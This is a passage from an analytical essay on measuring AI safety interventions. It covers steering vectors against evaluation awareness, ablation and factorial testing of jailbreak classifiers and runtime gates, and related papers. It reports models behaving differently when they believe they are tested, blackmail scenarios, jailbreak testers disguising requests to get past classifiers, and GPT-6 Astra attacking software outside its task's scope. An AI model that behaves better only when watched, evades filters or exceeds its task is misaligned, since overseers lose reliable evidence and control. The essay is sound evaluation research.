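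The random vectors make it unlikely that just any disturbance of the model would have done the same, but they are a weak check on whether the steering vector affects refusal directly. In a model whose activations contain 5,120 numbers per token, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of only about 0.011 with any given direction, including the refusal direction, so adding a random vector barely moves the activations along the refusal direction. A vector built from meaningful texts may overlap with that direction far more, and a comparison with random vectors would not reveal this.

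Only one of the awareness vectors, "Testing vs. Conversation," had much effect, which is also puzzling. It may capture awareness better than the others, but tests and conversations also differ in tone and subject, and the vector may capture some of those differences.

Counting how often a model mentions being tested has become a less reliable check on newer models. An article in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes an audit of Opus 4.6 that used natural-language autoencoders, whose descriptions of the model's activations pointed to cases where it thought it was being tested but did not say so. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Mythos, a later Anthropic model, also showed awareness in its behaviour that was missing from its written reasoning.

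### A model whose deployment behaviour is known

We don't know how Claude would have acted if it had mistaken the test for real use, so we can't say whether steering produced that behaviour. Hua, Qin and colleagues avoided this problem in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* (2026) by training a model to behave differently in tests and then trying to remove the difference with steering.

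The experiment used a harmless behaviour that is easy to count: adding type hints to Python code. These are optional short notes on what kind of data a piece of code expects. In the first of two training steps, the model read documents stating that it uses type hints during evaluation but not in deployment (ordinary use). After both steps, the frequency of type hints showed whether the model was treating a task as a test. Steering made the model write code as it does in deployment, even when the prompt contained a sign that the task was a test.

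This design can reveal errors that tests on Claude cannot. Suppose such a model adds type hints to 80% of its programs in tests and 10% in deployment. If steering lowers the rate in tests to 12%, it has almost reproduced the deployment behaviour. If steering lowers the rate to 2%, the steered test understates how often the model uses type hints in deployment. A strong vector could also make Claude misbehave more in tests than users would ever see, and the evaluator would have no known deployment behaviour to compare it with.

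Type hints also measure awareness without relying on what the model says. A follow-up post, *Measuring non-verbalised eval awareness*, examined the same models and found that they verbalised nearly all of their awareness by default. When told to answer immediately without reasoning, they showed significant awareness that they did not mention.

The success of steering here does not automatically carry over to safety tests. There is no obvious reason for an "evaluator" vector to act directly on type hints in a model that has not learned to connect the two. But it might act directly on refusal, because models see many requests in training that are both harmful and test-like, and the patterns for being tested and for refusing may well overlap before anyone builds a vector.

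### Vectors for unrelated traits

One way to look for direct effects is to steer with vectors unrelated to testing. A team at the UK AI Security Institute repeated Anthropic's approach on GLM-5, an open model released in February 2026, using a scenario where the model could blackmail someone. Vectors built from unrelated sentences reportedly changed the rate of blackmail as much as the vectors aimed at evaluation awareness.

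If unrelated vectors can change the blackmail rate as much as the awareness vectors do, a large change after steering is not evidence that awareness was responsible. The awareness vectors could still have worked by reducing awareness, and the unrelated ones in some other way.

Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, offer an explanation of why unrelated vectors affect safety. They built vectors for traits such as openness, sycophancy, hallucination and willingness to coordinate with other AI systems. For each trait, they ran the model on multiple-choice questions, once with the answer that shows the trait and once with the answer that doesn't, and averaged the differences in activations. They then used the vectors to steer six open models with 3 billion to 32 billion weights, and counted unsafe answers to 100 harmful requests.

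None of the traits was explicitly about refusing, but the vectors changed the rate of unsafe answers in every model. The rate typically changed by less than 15 percentage points on plain requests, but rose by up to 57 points and fell by up to 50 when Li and colleagues added a simple, published attack. The direction of the change was often hard to guess from the trait's name. Sycophancy and openness made the models less safe, as one might expect of more compliant models, but coordination with other AI systems made them safer.

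Geometry predicted the results better than meaning did. For each vector, Li and colleagues calculated its cosine similarity with the refusal direction, and how much the rate of unsafe answers changed per unit of steering strength. They then fitted a line for each model:

change per unit of strength = γ₀ + γ₁ × cosine similarity.

| Model | γ₁ | Share of variance explained (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 3 billion weights | 1.5 | 0.02 |
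| Llama, 7 billion | −36.5 | 0.87 |
| Gemma, 7 billion | −82.1 | 0.87 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | −125.2 | 0.85 |
| Qwen, 14 billion | −180.7 | 0.91 |
| Qwen, 32 billion | −193.4 | 0.88 |

A negative γ₁ means that vectors pointing along the refusal direction make the model safer and those pointing against it make it less safe. In the largest model, even a vector with a cosine similarity of −0.1 to the refusal direction would add about 19 points to the rate of unsafe answers per unit of strength, or 29 points at the highest strength in the study, compared with a perpendicular vector.

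These figures come from the attack that showed the clearest effect, and the reported statistics imply only about nine vectors per model. The relationship was also absent in the smallest model. More importantly, the line shows only a correlation between overlap and effect. To test whether the overlap causes the effect, Li and colleagues removed the part of each vector that lay along the refusal direction. This consistently reduced the vectors' effect on unsafe answers.

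The study shows that a vector can change refusals independently of the concept it is named after, and that researchers can measure its overlap with the refusal direction beforehand. It did not include a vector for evaluation awareness, but if a vector for "evaluator" points partly along the refusal direction, subtracting it will reduce refusals even when the model does not detect that it is being tested.

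Vectors that do concern testing can mix several concepts. The post *Steering towards "automated grading" degrades alignment* describes a vector built from 270 pairs of prompts, with a program grading the answer in one prompt of each pair and a person grading it in the other. Steering towards grading by a program made a model behave worse in scenarios about murder and corporate espionage, but slightly better in one about blackmail. A reader who commented on the post split the vector into a part for who does the grading and a part for the grading criterion. The unsteered model scored 19 on a measure of power-seeking. The original vector raised the score to 33, the first part raised it to 42, and the second lowered it to 13. A random vector gave 24. The reader describes this analysis as rushed, so the exact scores deserve little weight, but the original effect may well have been the sum of two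 opposing effects.

A better comparison for an awareness vector is therefore a set of vectors that come from meaningful but unrelated texts, have the same length as the awareness vector, and are applied at the same layers. Their effects show how much a meaningful vector changes behaviour when it has nothing to do with testing. This gives a baseline for steering, as the shuffled changes in MambaVision did for ablation. Some of these vectors should overlap with the refusal direction as much as the awareness vector does. If the awareness vector has a larger effect than those, its overlap with refusal cannot fully explain the effect.

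### Separating awareness from refusal

Feng and colleagues tried to measure how much each route contributes to the fall in refusals. They altered individual neurons instead of adding a vector. QwQ-32B has 1,769,472 neurons of the kind they studied.

The researchers first collected the model's reasoning on AgentHarm, and a second model marked the sentences that mentioned a test. For each neuron, they compared its average value within those sentences with its average in the rest of the same reasoning, then divided the difference by the spread of its values to get a score. They ranked the neurons by the size of this score and selected between 1,000 and 30,000 from the top. They then reran the model with each selected neuron fixed at its average outside the marked sentences. For comparison, they fixed the same number of randomly chosen neurons in the same layers, excluding the 50,000 with the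 highest scores.

Fixing 5,000 neurons, fewer than 0.3% of the total, almost eliminated mentions of testing. Across QwQ-32B, three training stages of OLMo 3 and several benchmarks, 12.6% to 51.8% of runs mentioned a test before the neurons were fixed, and at most 1.4% did afterwards. Fixing the random neurons had little effect. General ability, measured on three other benchmarks, did not decline much.

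Feng and colleagues also checked whether unspoken awareness fell, using a probe trained to distinguish test texts from deployment texts. On sentences that mentioned a test, fixing 30,000 neurons lowered the probe's score by 4.09, compared with 0.48 for random neurons. On the prompts alone, before the model had written anything, the reductions were 1.98 and 1.07. More than half of the reduction on prompts could therefore come from disturbing so many neurons. The probe was also only moderately accurate (AUROC 0.81), so a lower score is an uncertain sign of lower awareness.

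Refusals also fell among requests for which QwQ-32B mentioned no test either before or after the change. Fixing 30,000 neurons lowered the refusal rate on these requests from 56.5% to 46.4%, while fixing random neurons lowered it only to 54.5%. The loss of remarks about a test cannot explain the drop to 46.4%, and the general disturbance from fixing neurons seems to explain only about a fifth of it.

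Feng and colleagues then considered three routes from the neurons to refusal:

- The model no longer writes that it is being tested, and its answer depends on what it has written.
- Its unspoken awareness becomes weaker.
- The same neurons also add directly to the refusal direction, and fixing them removes that contribution.

To isolate the direct contribution, they ran a second version of the intervention that leaves it unchanged. Let Δ be the change that fixing the neurons makes to a layer's output, and let r be the refusal direction at that layer, scaled to length 1. The second version changes the output by Δ − (r·Δ)r instead, which keeps the output's component along r the same. Mentions of testing stayed near zero, but some of the refusals returned.

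Call the refusal rates A without intervention, B with the neurons fixed, and C with the refusal component protected. The total change is then

B − A = (C − A) + (B − C).

The second bracket is the part that runs directly through the refusal direction. With 10,000 neurons, A was 59.7%, B was 54.0% and C was 57.3%. Refusals fell by 5.7 points, and protecting the refusal component restored 3.3 of those points. Feng and colleagues split the remaining 2.4 points by whether the unaltered model had mentioned a test in that run. The table gives the shares for three neuron counts, with 95% intervals in brackets.

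| Neurons fixed | Fall in refusals | Lost remarks about a test | Unspoken awareness and other internal changes | Refusal component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 3.1 points | 10% (−9 to 31) | 39% (−7 to 87) | 51% (0 to 97) |
| 10,000 | 5.7 points | 4% (−6 to 12) | 39% (16 to 62) | 57% (35 to 83) |
| 20,000 | 9.3 points | 5% (−2 to 11) | 47% (32 to 63) | 48% (31 to 64) |

The spoken remarks explain little. With 10,000 neurons fixed, their 4% share amounts to about three fewer refusals among the 108 runs that had mentioned a test. Even this share is more likely too high than too low, for two reasons. Unspoken awareness also weakened in those runs, and the calculation attributes that effect to the remarks. And because the model chooses its words partly at random, some runs that mentioned a test and ended in refusal would not do so if repeated, even with the model unaltered.

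This agrees with the post that found little change after editing models' written reasoning, and it helps to explain the steering results. On AgentHarm, fixing 10,000 neurons lowered refusals to 22.3% and mentions of testing to 1.5%. The steering vector lowered refusals about as far, but mentions only to 11.0%. Fixing only 1,000 neurons sharply reduced mentions but hardly changed refusals. How often a model mentions tests can evidently change separately from how often it refuses.

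### What the shares depend on

The refusal component's share of the effect depends on what else has changed at the time. Suppose that fixing the neurons lowers refusals by 10 points, but by only 5 points when the refusal component is protected. The component's share is then one half. If researchers instead altered only the refusal component, refusals might fall by just 2 points, because unspoken awareness could still keep the model refusing, and the share would be one fifth. The two methods agree only if the routes don't interact, and Feng and colleagues report a share from one of the methods.

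The result also depends on the refusal directions being right. Feng and colleagues calculated one for each layer, by subtracting activations for requests the model usually accepts from those for requests it usually refuses, but did not test each one by intervention. When they used a single direction for all layers, the refusal component accounted for 35% or 55% of the change, depending on the number of neurons. Since refusal can involve several directions, some of its effect may be counted in the column for unspoken awareness. That column also includes any general damage from fixing so many neurons, because the baseline is the unaltered model, not the model with random neurons fixed. The column therefore gives an upper limit on the effect of unspoken awareness.

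The refusal component is harder to interpret. Feng and colleagues present it as evidence that the same neurons carry both awareness and refusal. Neurons closely aligned with the refusal direction were 4 to 6.5 times as common among the selected neurons as among random ones. But if recognising a test causes a model to refuse, something in the model has to turn that recognition into refusal, and neurons that respond to tests and add to the refusal direction would do that. Half of the fall in refusals could then be part of the effect of awareness rather than an alternative to it.

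Deciding between these readings requires knowing what activates the neurons. If the neurons respond to signs of a test in a harmless request, their contribution to refusal is a consequence of awareness. If they respond to harmful content whether or not it looks like a test, the overlap is a confounder. The method used to select the neurons doesn't settle this, because it compared sentences that mention a test with other sentences in the same reasoning, and a typical sentence mentioning a test was about whether the model follows its safety guidelines. Only 3 of the 147 sentences contained an explicit refusal, but 18 of 19 words typical of these sentences were also more common in reasoning that ended in refusal.

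The analysis of refusal covers one model, and the shares come from one benchmark. A natural next step is to repeat the analysis on a model like Hua and colleagues', where the behaviour in deployment is known.

### More than one kind of awareness

So far the experiments have treated evaluation awareness as a single quantity to turn up or down. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* reports that one open model, Qwen3-32B, sometimes remarks that the user is testing its ability to follow instructions and sometimes that the user is testing its limits. Under every steering condition tested, it complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often after the first kind of remark than after the second. A vector that suppresses both kinds could therefore change many individual answers without changing the overall compliance rate. The small effect of steering on Opus 4.5 might likewise be the net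 result of larger changes that offset each other.

Steering has also failed to show why a model behaves differently in tests. Researchers often suspect scheming, where a model hides its aims to avoid being retrained. Baek and colleagues propose a rival explanation, sycophancy towards researchers, where the model gives evaluators what they seem to expect. They steered OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B with two sets of features from a sparse autoencoder. One set concerned what evaluators want and how they rate answers, and the other being caught, protecting goals and being retrained. Steering with either set raised the model's measured evaluation awareness by a similar amount.

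A weakness in the measure could produce this result on its own. Baek and colleagues asked the model to add type hints to its code if it suspected a test, then gave it 50 prompts in the style of a researcher and 50 in the style of an ordinary user. They measured awareness by F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP and FP are the numbers of researcher and ordinary prompts that received type hints, and FN is the number of researcher prompts that did not. A model that adds hints to 20 researcher prompts and 5 ordinary ones scores 0.53. A model that adds them to every prompt scores 0.67, even though it doesn't distinguish the two styles. Any vector that makes the model write more type hints can therefore appear to raise its awareness. Steering with a set of unrelated features would have shown whether this happened.

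Baek and colleagues say that their results do not rule out scheming. The finding is still a useful warning, because a researcher who had tried only the scheming features might have taken the increase as evidence of scheming.

Steering can still help an evaluator who makes no claim about the cause. If a model misbehaves under moderate steering but still writes coherently and keeps its general abilities, its good test results depend on something that a small internal change can remove, which deserves investigation. Good behaviour under steering is reassuring only if there is independent evidence that the awareness has gone, and the model's mentions of testing no longer provide that evidence. The experiments on Claude make it plausible that awareness causes the good behaviour, but the overlap with refusal could explain some or all of the effect. In QwQ-32B, where researchers have measured that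 overlap, about half of the fall in refusals remains after they protect the refusal component, and nobody has yet shown how much of that half is due to awareness.

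## Switching safeguards on and off, singly and together

A steering vector may change much more than the property it is named after. A filter outside the model is easier to study because the developer can switch it off without altering the model.

### Constitutional Classifiers on and off

Anthropic has tested the same model with its jailbreak filters on and off. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes two filters, one that reads the user's message and one that reads the answer as the model writes it and stops it if it looks harmful. Both filters are language models trained on examples that another model generated from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden content.

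The main test used 5,681 jailbreak attempts about chemical weapons, built with techniques absent from the classifiers' training data. Both conditions used the same guarded model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet), attempts and grading.

| Measure | Classifiers off | Classifiers on |
|---|---|---|
| Successful jailbreaks | 86% | Under 5% |
| Refusals in ordinary conversations | Baseline | 0.38 points higher |
| Computing cost | Baseline | 23.7% higher |

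The classifiers prevented at least 81 successful jailbreaks per 100 attempts. The refusal figure comes from 5,000 real conversations and represents about 19 extra refusals. Both figures are necessary because a filter that blocked everything would have a perfect score in the first row. The refusal figure also applies to far more people than the jailbreak figure. If one conversation in 100,000 were an attack of this kind, then per 100,000 conversations the classifiers would refuse about 380 extra and prevent 0.81 jailbreaks, or roughly 470 extra refusals per jailbreak prevented.

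Sharma and colleagues had earlier asked outside testers to break a prototype, and paid them for successes. The testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on it, and none found a universal jailbreak. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, and no comparable group attacked an unguarded version, so the hours alone don't measure the classifiers' effect. The test also showed the need to check that a safeguard fully works when switched on, because a software fault had for a time let testers receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged an answer.

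The size of the effect depends on the prompts. For the test in the table, the researchers kept only attempts that worked on a model without safety training. They also reran a random tenth of the testers' prompts on systems with different safeguards.

| Safeguards in place | Successful jailbreaks |
|---|---|
| None | About 16% |
| Safety training | About 14% |
| Safety training and input classifier | 2% |
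| Safety training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

On these prompts, the two classifiers lowered the success rate by only 13.5 points, because the rate was already low without them. Sharma and colleagues think it was low because the testers had changed the meaning of their questions to get past the classifiers. The classifiers still stopped about 96% of the jailbreaks that succeeded against safety training alone, similar to the other test, where they stopped at least 94%.

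### When more than the safeguard changes

The next generation of classifiers is harder to assess. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares four systems that paid testers attacked. It counts a jailbreak as serious if it worked on more than five of eight target questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Guarded model | Serious jailbreaks found | Per million attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
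|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads question and answer together | Claude Opus 4 | 2 in 226,000 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| A cheap classifier that passes suspicious cases to a better one | Claude Opus 4 | 5 in 569,000 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| A probe that passes suspicious cases to a classifier | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

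The guarded model differs between the rows. For the last two systems, Anthropic also changed the testers' rewards and replaced four of the eight questions. Cunningham and colleagues argue that the choice of guarded model matters little, because earlier work found that the classifiers largely determine how robust the whole system is. Their argument is plausible, but this comparison doesn't test it.

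The difference could also be due to chance. If serious jailbreaks turned up at random at the rate in the top row, 198,000 attempts would yield 3.7 on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The bottom row is therefore weak evidence of an improvement over the top one.

The apparent drop in refusals also depends on the baseline. Cunningham and colleagues compare the new system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, a fall of almost nine tenths. Their own version of the older design refused 0.073% of traffic, and the fall from that rate is about a third.

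In a better-controlled part of the study, the researchers ran several classifiers on the same set of roughly 7,000 recorded attempts. They first adjusted each classifier to refuse 0.1% of a standard set of ordinary chats, so that none would look better merely because it blocked more. A probe combined with a separate classifier let fewer attacks through than either did alone, and fewer than two separate classifiers combined. The scores of the probe and the classifier were also less correlated than those of the two classifiers, which suggests that the probe and the classifier tend to miss different attacks.

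### A test with the classifiers off

In September 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published a test of GPT-6 Astra in a simulation, for which it had switched off the classifiers meant to block cyberattacks. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed an attack on software outside the scope of its task in 29.2% of runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs, and GPT-5.5 in none.

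The article mentions no runs with the classifiers on, and AISI's own one-line summary presents the result as a comparison with earlier OpenAI models. The gap of 22.9 points between Astra and Sol is therefore a difference between models, and even that reading requires that the classifiers were off for both. The classifiers' effect on Astra would be

effect = rate with classifiers on − 29.2%,

and the published figures supply only the second term. If the classifiers never cause an attack, they can prevent anywhere from none of these attacks to all of them. AISI notes that OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block this behaviour, but that is a statement about their purpose and does not say how often they succeed.

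An evaluator may test a model without its classifiers to learn what would happen if they failed, or how much they have to catch. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes jailbreak tests that also leave out the classifiers used in production, and explains that they measure only one layer of protection. The prompts in one of these tests came from programs instructed to break earlier models, which partly explains why those models scored lower. For conversations about self-harm and violence, OpenAI ran the same prompts with and without a safeguard that combines warning signs from across a user's conversations. Evaluators could make the same comparison for the cyber classifiers in a simulation like AISI's.

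Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that in a later AISI test, Astra and a newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra, took control of a well-protected simulated company network in every completed run, again with their safeguards disabled. AISI lists the disabled safeguards among the limits of the result. Repeating this test with the safeguards on would be an especially good way to measure their effect, because any reduction they caused in the 100% success rate would be easy to see.

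### Removing one safeguard at a time

Removing a system's safeguards one at a time can greatly understate their value, as with the school's homework helper. Suppose an evaluator gives the same prompts to four versions of a chatbot and measures the share of harmful answers.

| | No filter | Filter |
|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 40% | 10% |
| Safety training | 8% | 6% |

Removing the filter from the full system raises the rate from 6% to 8%, and removing the safety training instead raises it to 10%. Removing both raises it to 40%, an increase of 34 points, although adding the two separate increases would suggest only 6.

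The difference is the interaction, the amount by which one component's effect depends on whether the other is present. Let H₀₀ be the rate with neither safeguard, H₁₀ with the filter only, H₀₁ with training only, and H₁₁ with both. The filter lowers the rate by H₀₀ − H₁₀ = 30 points without training and by H₀₁ − H₁₁ = 2 points with it, so

interaction = (H₀₀ − H₁₀) − (H₀₁ − H₁₁) = 30 − 2 = 28 points.

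The same is true of the training, which lowers the rate by 32 points without the filter and 4 points with it. Each safeguard masks the other's effect, much as later layers in a model can compensate for a missing one.

Two safeguards can have an interaction this large even if they fail independently, because a harmful answer can only be prevented once. The filter alone lets through 10 of the 40 harmful answers, or a quarter, and training alone lets through 8, or a fifth. If their failures were independent, both would fail on 40% × 1/4 × 1/5 = 2% of requests, and the interaction would be 40 − 10 − 8 + 2 = 24 points. The other 4 of the 28 points arise because the full system's rate is 6% instead of 2%, meaning that requests that get past one safeguard are unusually likely to get past the other. A developer can reduce that part by combining safeguards that make different mistakes, as Cunningham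 and colleagues did with their probe and classifier.

### Dividing the credit

The safeguards in the example prevent 34 harmful answers per 100 prompts between them. How much of that is due to the filter depends on the order in which the developer adds them. The filter removes 30 points if it comes first and 2 if it comes second. The Shapley value, named after the economist Lloyd Shapley, averages a component's contribution over all possible orders:

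- Filter: (30 + 2) / 2 = 16 points
- Training: (32 + 4) / 2 = 18 points

The two shares add up to 34. With n components, the share of component i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [H(S) − H(S with i added)],

where H(S) is the harm rate with the set of components S in place, |S| is the number of components in S, and the sum runs over every set that leaves out i.

The Shapley value divides credit fairly, but it is a poor guide to most decisions. A developer who wants to drop the filter and keep the training needs to know that this would worsen the rate by 2 points. A company with no safeguards that is considering buying the filter needs to know that it would improve the rate by 30 points. The filter's Shapley value of 16 points doesn't match the change in either case.

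The reruns in *Constitutional Classifiers* have the same problem. Safety training removed 2 points, the input classifier 12 and the output classifier 1.5, but these figures are for the order in which Sharma and colleagues added the parts. The output classifier might have removed nearly as much as the input classifier did if it had been added first. The comparison covers four of the eight possible combinations of the three parts. None of the four has a classifier without safety training, so the results don't show whether the training still prevents anything once the classifiers are on.

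### Factorial designs

A full factorial design tests every combination of components, which means 2ⁿ combinations for n components that are each on or off. The main effect of a component is its average effect over all settings of the others. In the example, the filter lowers the rate by 30 points without training and by 2 points with it, so its main effect is −16 points. The main effect matches the Shapley share when there are two components, but the two measures can differ when there are three or more because they weight the combinations differently.

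The design uses data efficiently. If an evaluator collects 100 answers in each of the four cells, all 400 contribute to estimating both the main effect of the filter and the main effect of training. The evaluator should also report the interaction, since a main effect of −16 describes neither of the two situations well.

The number of combinations doubles with each new component, which is how OpenAI's nine measures after the Hugging Face incident came to 512. A fractional factorial design tests a carefully chosen subset, and its price is that some effects become impossible to tell apart. For example, suppose the chatbot also shows users a notice asking them to be polite, which has no effect on harm. An evaluator tests four of the eight combinations:

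| Filter | Training | Notice | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | On | On | 6% |
| On | Off | Off | 10% |
| Off | On | Off | 8% |
| Off | Off | On | 40% |

The average rate is 23% with the notice and 9% without it, so the notice appears to raise the rate of harm by 14 percentage points. These 14 points are half of the interaction between the filter and the training. In this subset the notice is on exactly when the other two are both on or both off, so its effect and their interaction produce the same pattern. Testing the other four combinations instead would make the notice appear to lower the rate by 14 points.

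Larger fractions reduce the problem. For nine components, 32 well-chosen combinations are enough to separate the main effects from the interactions between pairs, though some of those interactions remain mixed with one another. Engineers often accept this because they expect interactions to be small. That assumption is a poor one for safeguards, since developers add several layers so that one will work when another fails.

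Evaluators should also randomise the order of the runs. If they test every version without the filter on Monday and every version with it on Friday, an update to the model or the grading program in between will look like an effect of the filter. Order matters even more with human testers, because someone who attacks the unguarded version first brings that experience to the guarded one. It is therefore better to assign testers to versions at random.

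### Sham components

A sham component, like a placebo in medical research, resembles the real one in everything except the feature that is supposed to make it work. Suppose the filter in the example, used without safety training, blocks 35 of every 100 answers, of which 30 are harmful and 5 are harmless. A sham filter that blocked 35 answers at random would lower the harmful share from 40% to 26%. So 14 of the real filter's 30 points could come from how many answers it blocks, and the other 16 from which ones it blocks.

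If the prototype that refused 44% of ordinary traffic had instead refused 44% of the testers' prompts at random, the success rate would have fallen from 14% to about 8%, far above the 0.5% that Sharma and colleagues measured. A harder comparison would be a crude filter that refuses every question about the forbidden subjects, harmful or not, which would test whether the classifiers detect harm or only the topic. This is worth testing because the improved classifiers' extra refusals were more noticeable among questions about chemistry.

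### A factorial study of safety gates

One preprint applies both ideas to safety gates, separate modules that check an AI system while it runs. *Factorial Ablation for Causal Isolation of Runtime Alignment Mechanisms in Autonomous AI* tests every combination of three types of gate, two generators of temptations to misbehave and two states of a ledger, for a total of 12 (3×2×2). Adding a sham gate as a fourth type brings the total to 16 (4×2×2). The study has 11,700 trials. It is posted on Zenodo, a repository that doesn't require peer review, and its entry there names no journal.

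The preprint calls the gate the dominant factor, with a partial eta-squared of 0.924. This statistic is a share of variance:

partial η² = SS(gate) / [SS(gate) + SS(error)],

where SS(gate) is the variation between the averages for the different gates, and SS(error) is the variation among trials run under the same conditions. Variation due to the temptations and the ledger is left out of the denominator.

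A safeguard can account for a large share of the variance in a constructed test and still have a small effect in ordinary use. Suppose every trial in a test contains a strong temptation, and half of the trials run with a gate. The system misbehaves in 98% of trials without the gate and 2% of trials with it, so the gate accounts for 92% of the variance. In ordinary use, perhaps one request in 10,000 contains such a temptation. The same gate, working just as well, would then prevent slightly less than one incident per 10,000 requests and account for about 0.005% of the variance. The share of variance therefore depends on how often the researchers present temptations, as well as on the gate.

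A factor with four levels can have a high partial eta-squared because one level differs greatly from the rest, so a high value doesn't show whether the real gates reduced misbehaviour more than the sham did. The difference in misbehaviour between a real gate and the sham would show this directly. The very small p-value (below 10⁻¹⁰) adds little, because with 11,700 trials split evenly between two conditions, a difference of about 6 percentage points around a rate of 50% would be enough to produce it.

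The preprint openly reports the gates' weaknesses. An automated attack called GCG evaded them in 94% of cases, a language model that adapted its attempts in 46%, and human testers in 51.3%. The preprint also reports that a trained version of the gate caught 99.4% of 720 harmful requests from benchmarks it had not seen, but this figure is hard to interpret without a false-alarm rate. The preprint presents its measurement method as its contribution and does not claim that the gates are robust. It reports two replications by people outside the project, which is a good sign for the method.

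### Three layers removed together

Sohail and Haider (2026), in *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI*, planned to remove safeguards separately but tested only their combined removal. They built a control layer between a language model and the software that a business uses to manage its clients. Three of its safeguards can be switched off:

- Permission filtering shows the model only the actions that the current user may perform.
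- Validation checks a proposed action for missing or invalid details before it runs.
- Confirmation holds sensitive actions until a person approves them.

The study ran each of 25 scenarios twice with GPT-4o-mini, once with all three safeguards on and once with all three off. With the safeguards on, the system completed 23 tasks and took no unsafe actions. With them off, it completed 17 and twice changed or added information for the wrong client.

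The difference in unsafe actions could easily be due to chance. If the safeguards made no difference, both unsafe actions would fall in the unprotected runs a quarter of the time. The difference in completed tasks is more convincing. Six tasks succeeded only with the safeguards on and none succeeded only with them off. A split that uneven, in either direction, would happen by chance about 3% of the time. But the researchers designed most of the scenarios to provoke failures, so the gap in everyday work is probably smaller.

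Sohail and Haider specified three further tests, each with one safeguard off, and left them to future work. They nevertheless claim to have confirmed their hypothesis that disabling each layer increases the failures it targets without affecting others. The experiment can't support this, because it never disabled just one layer. One of their results is evidence against the hypothesis. With permission filtering off, the model proposed three actions that the user was not allowed to perform, and the business software's own checks rejected all three.

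The cause of the two wrong-client errors is also unknown. The researchers say that either a request for clarification or the confirmation step could have caught them. If each would have been enough on its own, the planned tests, which remove one safeguard at a time, would show no harm and so miss the value of both. Testing all eight combinations would take 200 runs for one pass through the scenarios.

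Sohail and Haider defend single trials by arguing that some of these safeguards are fixed rules in code, so an action the software hides from the model stays hidden every time the test is repeated. This is a fair argument about whether a rule works as written, but preventing harm also depends on what the model does instead and what the other checks catch, and both can vary.

The safeguards did more than block actions. When a request lacked an email address and phone number, validation returned a list of the missing fields, and the model asked the user for them in its next message. Without validation, the model received a general error message and needed three rounds. Switching off validation removed both a barrier and a source of information. A sham version that listed the missing fields but let the action proceed would separate these two effects. Confirmation also adds a pause as well as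 a person's judgement, and the researchers suspect that the pause itself helped with tasks of several steps. An automatic approval that took as long as a person's would test that, but the automatic approvals in their experiment took less than a hundredth of a second.

### Safeguards that change each other's inputs

A filter's catch rate depends on which answers reach the filter. In the example with four versions of a chatbot, the same filter stops 30 of 40 harmful answers (75%) from the untrained model but only 2 of 8 (25%) from the trained model. The rate falls because training has already prevented most of the answers that were easy to catch. A company that buys a filter because of its 75% catch rate may get a lower rate if its own model is already well trained.

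When one safeguard controls which inputs reach another, it may not be clear what removing it means. In the newest system that Cunningham and colleagues describe, a probe monitors all conversations and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier. If an evaluator removes the probe and nothing reaches the classifier, both safeguards are effectively off. If everything reaches the classifier instead, the system costs far more to run and may become safer in some cases. For conversations that reach the classifier, the final score is 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score, so without the probe the evaluator also has to choose a replacement value or a new formula. Ablating a component inside a model raises the same problem of choosing a replacement, and the evaluator should state the choice along with the result.

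In long tasks, a safeguard also changes what the model does next. An agent whose first attempt is blocked may try another route, so a classifier could stop most of the harmful steps it sees without preventing many attacks from being completed. A test like AISI's should therefore compare the share of runs that end in a completed attack with and without the classifiers.

### Users and models that adapt

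Real attackers tailor their prompts to the safeguards they face. The testers in *Constitutional Classifiers* disguised their questions to get past the classifiers. Without classifiers, they could have asked more directly and obtained more useful answers, so the 14% success rate on their prompts probably understates what they could have achieved against safety training alone. A fixed set of old attacks has the opposite weakness, because it can make a new safeguard look stronger than it will be once attackers have studied it.

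A safeguard's effect on a given set of prompts and its effect when people can respond to it are different estimands. An evaluator can estimate the second by randomly assigning testers to a guarded or an unguarded version and giving both groups the same time and rewards. This is closer to what happens after release, though paid testers may differ from real attackers.

Adapting to a safeguard can also lower the quality of the answers attackers get. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on graduate-level science questions using two attacks that disguise requests and answers. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one attack and to 49% with the other. A classifier that forces attackers to use such disguises can therefore reduce harm even when it fails to block them, but a count of successful jailbreaks doesn't measure this effect. The count can also include successes that came from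 exploiting the grading. Sharma and colleagues found that testers often succeeded this way, for instance with very long answers that happened to mention enough of the expected points, and the researchers believe that many of these answers were much less useful than their scores implied.

Models may adapt too. AISI said the main limitation of its Astra test was the model's awareness of the simulation, a form of evaluation awareness. Astra often asked for permission before attacking. An automatic reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval. If a person had answered, the rate of completed attacks might have been quite different, even with the classifiers off.

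A model could also behave better because it expects to be monitored. OpenAI tracks how often Astra's written reasoning considers how its work will be graded, rewarded or monitored. Switching off a monitor without telling the model would leave any deterrent effect in place, so the test would measure only what the monitor blocks. A factorial design can separate the two effects by independently varying whether the monitor is on and whether the model is told it is on. Suppose that, with the monitor off, unsafe actions occur in 10% of runs when the model is told it is off and in 4% when the model is told it is on. The expectation of being monitored would then lower the rate of unsafe actions by 6 percentage points on its own, provided that the model believes what it is told.

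## Retraining with and without a safety ingredient

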